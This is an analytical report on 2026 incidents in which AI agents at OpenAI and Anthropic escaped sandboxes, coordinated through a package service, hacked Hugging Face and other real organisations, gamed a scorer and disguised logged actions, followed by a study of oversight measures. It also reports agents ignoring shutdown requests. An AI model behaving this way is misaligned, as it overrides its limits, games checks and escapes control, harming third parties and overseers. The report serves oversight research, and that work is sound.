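OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer intended to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package service. That service was a shared resource, and the agents turned it into a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, which OpenAI also published on 26 August, give the chronology:

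- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent that could not find a file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own.
- **26 May:** Agents used the service to reach the internet.
- **26 June:** Agents gained administrator rights over the service.
- **4 July:** Heavy agent activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July.
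- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt service and reached the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.
- **13 to 19 July:** Agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to start shutting down the tests.

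The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For this investigation, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining records mostly from 7 to 13 July. They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

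The group was loosely organised. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Most of the agents that looked for help had tasks they could not complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Many had already obtained the right answer illegitimately but expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

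### Warnings that nobody put together

People at OpenAI noticed parts of this well before 19 July.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who dealt with the July outage were unaware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
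| 5 July | Responders to the outage found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | They repaired the service, and tests resumed two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |

By 5 July, staff had seen the message board, the internet access and the takeover of the service. But the people deciding whether to restart the tests apparently did not have all three facts, and they treated the outage as a security fault they could repair. The records existed, so this was a failure to interpret and share observations. A high-reliability organisation would have discussed the May sighting as a near miss.

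The warnings look more obvious in a table than they would have at the time, because staff received them weeks apart and presumably among other alerts that led to nothing. OpenAI still accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early warnings. It says it is writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

### Was it a normal accident?

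The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay published nine days before OpenAI's full report, argues that complicated technology makes such events practically inevitable. It compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experimental program that spread out of control to some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the founding of the first computer emergency response team, and the essay argues that society should learn from the OpenAI incident in the same way.

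The essay borrows Perrow's conclusion without checking whether OpenAI's system had the two properties his theory requires. One of them, complexity, fits well, because thousands of agents depended on one service and affected one another through it in ways nobody had planned. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other models away from their own work.

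Tight coupling is harder to find. The agents did react to one another quickly. On 11 July, hundreds of them dropped other projects once a way into Hugging Face appeared on the board, and over 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been there for at least four hours joined the attack. But the people involved had far more slack than Knight Capital's engineers, who had 45 minutes. Two months passed between the first note and the attack, and the tests were not urgent, since OpenAI had already halted them for two days in July.

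The incident was only partly a normal accident. The connections surprised everyone, but there was time to respond. That is closer to Kroll and colleagues' view that people often know about a hazard and don't act on it. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, had it been running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

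### Anthropic's single agents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of the runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems.

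In each run, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a machine in a fictional network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Neither company knew the connection was open. The instructions did not limit where Claude could search.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did this in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it in about an hour. In the third, an internal research model could not reach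 its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic began its review on a Thursday and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. However, the first search had missed some transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

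Anthropic counts seven runs across the four incidents. In each, a single copy of Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without coordinating with any other agent. The oldest case had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it arguably had reason to treat the systems it found as part of a simulation. In September, after closer study of the first three incidents, Anthropic withdrew that assessment. It now says the models showed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish the task).

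The change is based partly on experiments in which researchers edited the evidence a model had seen, then restarted it from a point in the original transcript. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the proof was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

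Anthropic acknowledges that it relied on what Claude wrote to make overly strong claims about what Claude believed. New automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested them. They missed the Mythos 5 case because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did catch it. Both people and the monitors that read the reasoning misinterpreted these records, even though the records covered one agent working alone, with no messages between agents to interpret.

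On 9 October, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It lists cases on real websites in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

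In September, Anthropic said the earlier misbehaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are mild, but they weaken that reassurance. Working around a restriction to finish a task is a smaller version of the same behaviour, and Anthropic collected these examples from internal use as well as from tests.

### The two sets of incidents compared

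The table rates both sets by the same procedure as the older automated systems. The ratings have the same weakness, because they also come from accounts written afterwards.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 in the attack | One in each of seven runs |
| Autonomy | High, with wide discretion | High, with wide discretion |
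| Complexity as designed | Low, apart from one shared service | Low |
| Complexity in operation | High | Moderate, because of the open internet |
| Coupling | Tight among the agents, loose for the people | Loose |
| Conditions that failed | All four | Knowledge, observation, control |
| Would approving each action have helped? | In principle, but there were too many to check by hand | Probably, if the reviewer had known that the network was open |

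The last entry for Anthropic needs its qualification because a reviewer could have approved Mythos 5's attempt to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. The attempt would surely have seemed odd to anyone watching, but Anthropic's staff also believed that the network was closed, and a reviewer who believed this could have taken the attempt for a harmless part of a simulation.

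Both systems were highly autonomous and went unnoticed, which fits the autonomy view. Anthropic's cases matter more here because they come close to the calculator agent's combination of high autonomy and low complexity. They involved one agent and one task, yet nobody noticed for months, which suggests that complexity is not the only thing that makes oversight hard.

Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed mainly because nobody was looking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had ended. Once staff looked, they found three of the four incidents within a day or so. OpenAI's incident was much harder to reconstruct. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and their records still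 left out a small part of the activity. This suggests that autonomy allowed the failures to go unwatched and that interaction between agents made them hard to understand. The difficulty may instead be due to scale, since 1,200 unconnected agents would also have produced a great deal to read.

### The best case for autonomy

Hugging Face researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli had set out the general argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* before OpenAI's agents attacked their company. The paper describes five levels of agent, which differ in what the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths, at the third it selects tools, and at the fourth it decides how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs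 new code.

The four researchers argue that every step up this scale passes a decision from a person to a model that makes mistakes. If the model only produces text, a mistake gives someone a wrong sentence to read. If it also selects tools, it may select the wrong one, and if it works through many steps, each mistake can cause others. People who trust the system too much then add to the damage. The researchers grant that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient, and they support semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. But they oppose building "fully autonomous" agents, which can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such agents could override human control altogether.

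They base this on a review of product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, not on measured rates of harm. Their scale mixes autonomy with permissions, since a developer grants the ability to run new code. An agent that writes code and waits for a person to approve each run would be hard to place on this scale.

The 2026 incidents support the paper's argument with evidence it could not have included. OpenAI's agents could write and run code, but OpenAI had set constraints, so by this definition they were not supposed to be fully autonomous. They became fully autonomous by getting past the constraints. An assessor who relied on the design documents would have rated their autonomy too low.

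The same assessor would have underrated their complexity. A diagram of the system in early May would have shown thousands of separate agents, each with one line to the package service. Using Perrow's signs, the assessor would have identified the service as a shared connection and a possible weakness. But the diagram would not have shown any links between the agents' reasoning, or between any agent and Hugging Face, because the agents made those connections themselves. After OpenAI erased the message board and closed the routes it knew about, agents established new ones within about a day of the tests restarting.

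Removing a connection may only prompt an agent that looks for ways around obstacles to search for another. Pumps and valves don't do this, and if Knight Capital had deleted its old code, the dangerous connection would have been gone for good. To that extent, autonomy makes a system more complex, and an organisation cannot rely on a simple design to keep it simple.

Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised. All the examples they saw were small tests, and the agents' reasoning concerned the automated scorer, not human readers. Even so, overseers normally rely on logs to show what happened, and a sufficiently resourceful agent can make those logs misleading.

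This argument depends on discretion. A rating based only on approvals would put a script that pays invoices every night at the same level as OpenAI's agents, even though the script will never set up a message board.

One finding comes close to a test of autonomy within a single system. OpenAI varied how much reasoning agents could do before they had to finish, and agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to probe their surroundings and use the message board. A larger allowance gives an agent more time to work unsupervised while its permissions stay the same. But extra reasoning also makes a model more capable, and agents were also more likely to behave this way on harder tasks. The finding covers how often agents misbehaved, but not how well people could detect it.

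### Were permissions the real cause?

The simplest explanation for the damage Anthropic's agents did is that they had an internet connection they should not have had. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. With that isolation, the models would have been just as autonomous, but at worst they would have failed a test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the disclosures raised new questions about how AI developers secure their test environments.

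Only about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 runs in the first review led to a break-in, although the agents in the rest presumably had much the same freedom. The total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained access, so this isn't the rate of misbehaviour among agents with an open connection. But it does show that autonomy alone was not enough to cause a break-in. Similarly, the traders' programs were just as autonomous on the quiet days before the 2010 crash.

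Permissions explain the OpenAI incident less well, because the agents used the internet and talked to one another without OpenAI's permission. Defining their permissions as whatever they were able to reach would explain the incident only in hindsight, since nobody could have listed those permissions in advance. Calling a system complex after an accident has the same weakness.

A prompt can also seem to set a limit without doing so. In Anthropic's test, Claude was told that it had no internet access, which described the environment but didn't prohibit access. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, because that still applies if the network turns out to be open. The same post mentions a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Closing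 the connection would have prevented the harm there too, but some tests need internet access, and the result then depends on how the agent uses it.

### Capability and alignment

A weaker model with the same freedom would have stayed in OpenAI's sandbox because it could not have found a way out. OpenAI says its models are now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are inadequate. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

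An agent's capability limits what it can do but is a poor guide to how it will behave. Anthropic's models used basic, well-known techniques in the July cases. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, although one would expect newer models to do so more often if danger simply followed capability. At OpenAI, the research model that carried out most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part but did much less.

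These differences suggest that alignment matters. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developers and users intend. OpenAI names four alignment faults: cheating to get a high score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. It found that some of this behaviour increased during training, where successful cheating sometimes earned a reward.

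Anthropic tested that explanation directly. Its researchers further trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers judged open to cheating, then put it through simulated security incidents, partly modelled on OpenAI's. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. All the models had the same autonomy and permissions, so this is the cleanest comparison available for any of the rival explanations. However, the incidents were simulated, and another language model made up the results of each action.

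In OpenAI's experiments, agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The underlying model was no better aligned, so rating it alone would not have captured the effect of those instructions and software.

After a serious incident, METR wants investigators to establish what "motives" drove the agent, as The Decoder reports. METR also says it has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Establishing motives would help explain why agents misbehave, but not why people failed to notice. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board before the attack, and Anthropic held transcripts of every break-in for months. Better-aligned agents would have misbehaved less, but their overseers would have been no better at detecting misbehavior.

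Alignment is also hard to rate beforehand. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tested a task that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. An assessor can tell from an agent's design whether it needs approval or has a network connection, but not how it will behave when it gets stuck.

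An agent's alignment can also depend on other agents. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, called the attack unethical in their reasoning and refused to join. Another hesitated for the same reason, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took the message as authorisation and went ahead. Under Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy, the user can be another AI system, so stopping to wait for that message made the agent less autonomous.

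## A worked assessment and the choice of oversight measures

An assessor usually has to rate a system before it has had any incidents. Two invented systems show how an assessor might do this. Their figures are illustrative, and a real assessment should use measurements instead.

System A handles refunds for an online shop, which receives 2,000 requests over an eight-hour day. Five narrow AI components process each case in sequence: they read the customer's message, find the order, apply the returns policy, calculate the amount and prepare the payment. A sixth component, the checker, approves or rejects the result. All six read from and write to the same records. The shop pays an approved refund within five minutes, and one employee reviews a sample.

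System B is a single agent that rewrites the shop's billing program. It works for ten hours on a copy, with no access to the internet or the live program, and it chooses its own methods. Nothing takes effect until an engineer accepts the finished work.

Systems A and B are hard to rank by autonomy. Nobody approves most of A's refunds, so A counts as highly autonomous, though its components have almost no discretion. B has wide discretion, but a person approves the only step with real consequences. An assessor should record both facts about each system rather than average them. B's rating may also depend on who is in charge of it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work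 explained only 2 per cent.

### How many wrong refunds get through

Suppose that each of A's five working components is right 98 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. A case comes out right only if all five are, so the chance is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. The other 9.6 per cent is about 192 wrong cases a day. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that with 99 per cent accuracy at each step, only 36.6 per cent of 100-step tasks finish without an error.

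How many of the 192 reach a customer's bank account depends on the checker.

| Checker | Share of wrong cases it catches | Wrong refunds paid per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 192 |
| Its errors are unrelated to the other components' | 80% | 38 |
| It shares the other components' blind spots | 30% | 135 |

If neither checker ever rejects a correct case, the better one is right on 98 per cent of all cases and the worse one on 93 per cent. The worse checker lets through 3.5 times as many wrong refunds, even though the gap in accuracy looks small in a test report.

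Assuming that the five components fail independently may also overstate the number of errors. If all five fail on the same 40 difficult cases, only 40 cases come out wrong. A checker that uses the same model would probably fail on many of those 40 as well. The shop can avoid guessing by running several hundred old cases with known answers through the whole pipeline and counting the errors.

Someone also has to deal with the cases the checker rejects. The better checker catches 154 wrong cases a day, which would take a person 7.7 hours at three minutes each. If it also rejected 5 per cent of the correct cases, that would add 90 cases and bring the total to more than 12 hours. A good checker can therefore use up all the human attention the shop had set aside for oversight.

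If other staff handle the rejected cases, the reviewer can spend all eight hours of her day on approved ones. At three minutes per case, she can review 160, or 8 per cent of the day's 2,000. A random sample of that size would contain about three of the 38 wrong refunds, or 11 of the 135. Reviewing all 2,000 cases would take 100 hours a day, which would require 12 or 13 reviewers.

Imperfect reviewers can still catch many of the hazards that an AI system misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) considers a person who spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI system that spots 70 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, only 6 per cent of hazards get past both, or 15 per cent if the person is tired and spots only half. Radpour warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI. In System A, the reviewer sees only refunds that the checker has approved, which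 gives her a reason to defer. The shop could mix in some rejected cases and hide the checker's verdicts, though each rejected case would take the place of an approved one in her sample.

### Counting connections

If A's six components worked in a straight chain, they would have five links. The shared store lets any component affect any other, which makes 15 possible links. On the cyclomatic measure that Sammarco used, the chain scores 1 and the fully connected version scores 11. Through the store, one component can cause another to fail without either sending the other a message. For example, the component that prepares payments might rewrite a customer's name in the store to suit the bank's format, and the component that finds orders could then fail on that customer's next request.

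If each of the six components can be idle, working, waiting or failed, the system has 4⁶, or 4,096, joint states, which is too many to test by hand. The straight chain has the same number, so the count, like Wolf's refinery index, reflects size and not connections.

By Perrow's criteria, A is complex because of the store and tightly coupled because payments leave so quickly. B is simple because it has one agent and one copy of a program, and loosely coupled because the engineer can leave the result unread for a week. B's rating holds as long as the copy stays sealed. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes, and Anthropic's test environment was open without anyone knowing, so someone should test whether the copy is sealed before relying on the rating.

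### Racing the fault

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides an intervention into four steps that can overlap: detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. An assessor can estimate how long the steps take together and compare that with the time from a fault to irreversible harm.

Suppose an employee updates the returns policy in A's shared store and types 300 days instead of 30. One request in 20 comes from a customer whose 30 days have passed, and A now pays all of these. The checker uses the same policy, so it approves the refunds. The reviewer looks at a new case every three minutes, so she takes an hour on average, or 20 cases, to reach a wrong one. If she then takes half an hour to trace the cause and ten minutes to get A stopped, the error lasts 100 minutes. In that time A handles about 417 cases and pays about 21 refunds in error, and the money for each is gone after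 five minutes.

Suppose the shop holds every refund for four hours before paying. The reviewer still needs 40 minutes to understand and stop the fault, so she has 200 minutes to notice it before the first wrong payment goes out. She sees 66 cases in that time, and the chance that none of them is wrong is 0.95⁶⁶, or about 3 per cent. If she recognises only half of the wrong cases she sees, her chance of missing the fault in time rises to about 19 per cent. The software is as autonomous as before and makes as many errors, but the shop can now usually correct them before paying.

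No such race arises with B before the engineer accepts its work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues for reviewing an agent's code before it joins a product instead of auditing it afterwards, because a slow review then delays the product rather than letting harm through. For faults found later, the paper recommends tracing everything the agent has contributed since the last clean version and withdrawing it until someone has rechecked it.

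The difficulty with B is the review itself. If the agent has changed 4,000 lines of code and the engineer reads 400 lines an hour, she needs ten hours to review the changes, as long as the agent took to make them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and 51 per cent had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. In principle the engineer can take all the time she needs, but her manager may want the new program sooner.

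### Connecting B to live systems

Suppose the shop gives B direct access to five live systems: the billing program, the customer records, the payment service, the email service and the stock database. The shop also drops the final acceptance, because the agent's changes now take effect as it makes them.

One agent and five live systems again make six parts with 15 possible pairs. The agent uses each system directly, and the systems already affect one another. A change to the customer records can alter an invoice, which can trigger an email and a payment. So a single agent can be part of a system as complex as a pipeline of six.

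If the agent acts every 30 seconds, it takes 1,200 actions in ten hours. An engineer who checks the log once an hour will find a fault after half an hour on average. If she needs another 20 minutes to understand it and a minute to stop the agent, about 100 more actions will have taken effect before the agent stops.

| | System A | System B, sealed | System B, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | None for most refunds | A person accepts the result | None |
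| Discretion | Low | High | High |
| Complexity | High | Low | High |
| Coupling | Tight | Loose | Tight |
| Time from fault to irreversible harm | 5 minutes | No limit before acceptance | Seconds |
| Time to notice, understand and stop | About 100 minutes | As long as the review takes | About 50 minutes |

B has the same discretion in both versions, so discretion alone cannot explain why the live version is so much harder to oversee. Autonomy may still be part of the reason, because removing the acceptance step took away an approval, which raises the autonomy rating. It also took away slack, which tightens the coupling. The shop could separate these changes by connecting B in stages, first letting the agent read live data while the engineer still accepts the result, and then allowing it to write to one system at a time.

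### Removing parts and shared resources

Sometimes the simplest way to reduce complexity is to use less AI. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether a task needs an autonomous agent at all. Ordinary software can find an order and calculate an amount. If it did both without error, A would have three fallible components and a success rate of 0.98³, so about 118 cases a day would be wrong instead of 192. The better checker would reduce the 118 to 24. The shop would have to write and maintain the code, which would handle unusual requests less flexibly.

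The shop could also replace the shared store with forms that each component fills in for the next. That would cut the possible links from 15 to five. Barrak's experiment is fairly good evidence for such handovers, at least on accuracy. But later components would receive less information. The checker, for example, should receive the customer's original message, which means adding a link back. That link is probably worth adding, because a checker that receives only the previous component's summary can't detect what the summary left out.

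### Delays and limits on volume

A four-hour hold makes A's customers wait four hours longer for their refunds. It also creates a queue of up to 1,000 unpaid refunds, which the shop has to protect and any stop procedure has to cover. The shop could reduce both problems by paying small refunds at once and holding only large ones. The case for delays is mostly arithmetic, but it depends on somebody reviewing the refunds during the hold. If nobody reviews refunds at night, a four-hour hold that starts at midnight delays payment without adding oversight.

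A limit on volume works even when nobody is monitoring the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before people understand the problem, as the trading halt did in 2010. Suppose A normally pays $80,000 in refunds a day and stops automatically at $100,000. If a fault at midday makes every refund ten times too large, A will reach the limit in 36 minutes. The mistyped returns policy, however, adds only about $4,000 a day and would never trigger the limit. Limits therefore suit large, fast failures, but they can also block genuine refunds on busy days. After Christmas, genuine refunds might pass $100,000 by the afternoon, and staff who have to lift the limit every January may leave it off.

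### Stop procedures that someone has tried

In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes. Riders walked past him, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the case to show that a stop can fail even when the danger is visible and anyone may act. Stopping AI agents is harder because several organisations may share control and a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere.

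Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In about 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional (such as the authority to act) for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. The 80 per cent figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is, because the incidents exclude systems that someone stopped before they did harm.

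In System A, switching off the first component would leave about 20 cases in progress, which would still end in payments. With the four-hour hold, as many as 1,000 cases would be waiting. The stop therefore has to act on the payments as well. For agents that start other agents, Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down the first agent also shut down all the others, and that each agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

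An agent may also carry on after someone tells it to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests for this by inserting a shutdown request into a recorded run and letting the agent verify that the request is genuine. Agents that continued gave reasons that included the importance of finishing the task and doubts about the request's authority. A shop that ran B live would need a stop that works without the agent's cooperation, such as withdrawing its passwords. Practising the stop takes working time and may leave work half-finished, but it is much better to discover that at a quiet time than during a fault.

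### Narrower permissions

The shop could give B read-only access to live systems, or access to billing but not to email. About half the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues already restricted their agents' access.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, calls sealed environments safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Permissions also do little to keep an agent to its task. If B may edit any file in the billing program, for example, it can rewrite the tax rules when asked only to fix the date format. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that agents did more than their users had asked while staying within their permissions. It also found that agents look for another route when a user denies a request.

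### A different model as checker

Adding a second checker to A should catch more errors, but how many depends on whether the two checkers miss the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the wrong cases and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

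p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker misses 10 per cent of problems and a second misses 5 per cent. Both will miss the same problem 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 5 per cent of the time if the first checker also misses everything the second one misses.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on claims with known answers. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The table applies those figures to A's 192 wrong cases, assuming two checkers that each miss 20 per cent.

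| Second checker | Correlation | Wrong refunds that both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 38 |
| Same family | 0.36 | 19 |
| Different family | 0.26 | 16 |
| Fully independent | 0 | 8 |

A second checker halves the errors, and choosing it from a different family saves only three more refunds a day. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing families. Both checkers in a pair accepted 8.9 per cent of the false claims when they came from different families and 9.8 per cent when they came from the same family, and a second method reversed this difference. They conclude that the checkers' accuracy matters more than their variety.

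Adding more checkers brings diminishing returns. Patel and colleagues calculate that a vote among five models, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, would be wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. On 5.1 per cent of the items, all nine were wrong, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a better result for labelling products in online shops. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each individual judge.

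In those experiments, models judged fixed claims or labels. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested something closer to real review by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and scripts that an AI model had written. Two reviews by that same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original.

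The advantage of variety may also shrink. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. For A, a second checker would add 2,000 model calls a day, another supplier and another set of typical failures for staff to learn. It would also approve the mistyped returns policy if it read from the same data store, so the shop should first give it a separate copy of the policy.

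### Approving by habit

If an engineer had to approve each of the live agent's 1,200 actions and spent a minute on each, she would need 20 hours to supervise ten hours of the agent's work. She would probably speed up, and there is now a good deal of evidence about what happens when reviewers do that.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A classifier that automatically blocks risky actions stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

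The testers also added little to the automatic classifier. It let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5 per cent. An organisation that put a human approver after the classifier could expect a similarly small gain, unless the approver worked differently from the testers.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing approvals with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and developers may take more care with their own files. But Anthropic reports that in actual use, users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That is not encouraging, although most requests are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate is not itself a sign of carelessness.

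In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent did so, and the difference between them and other developers was not statistically significant. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help, since 70 per cent of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The most experienced users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

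Code reviewers also seem to approve more out of habit over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and the number of comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approvals of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study had no measure of quality that could rule this out.

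Besides causing fatigue, many approval requests give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user could undo the action, so that people can focus on actions they couldn't undo.

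People are more likely to object when they have something to assess. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for permission. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they at least suggest that users read the plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets.

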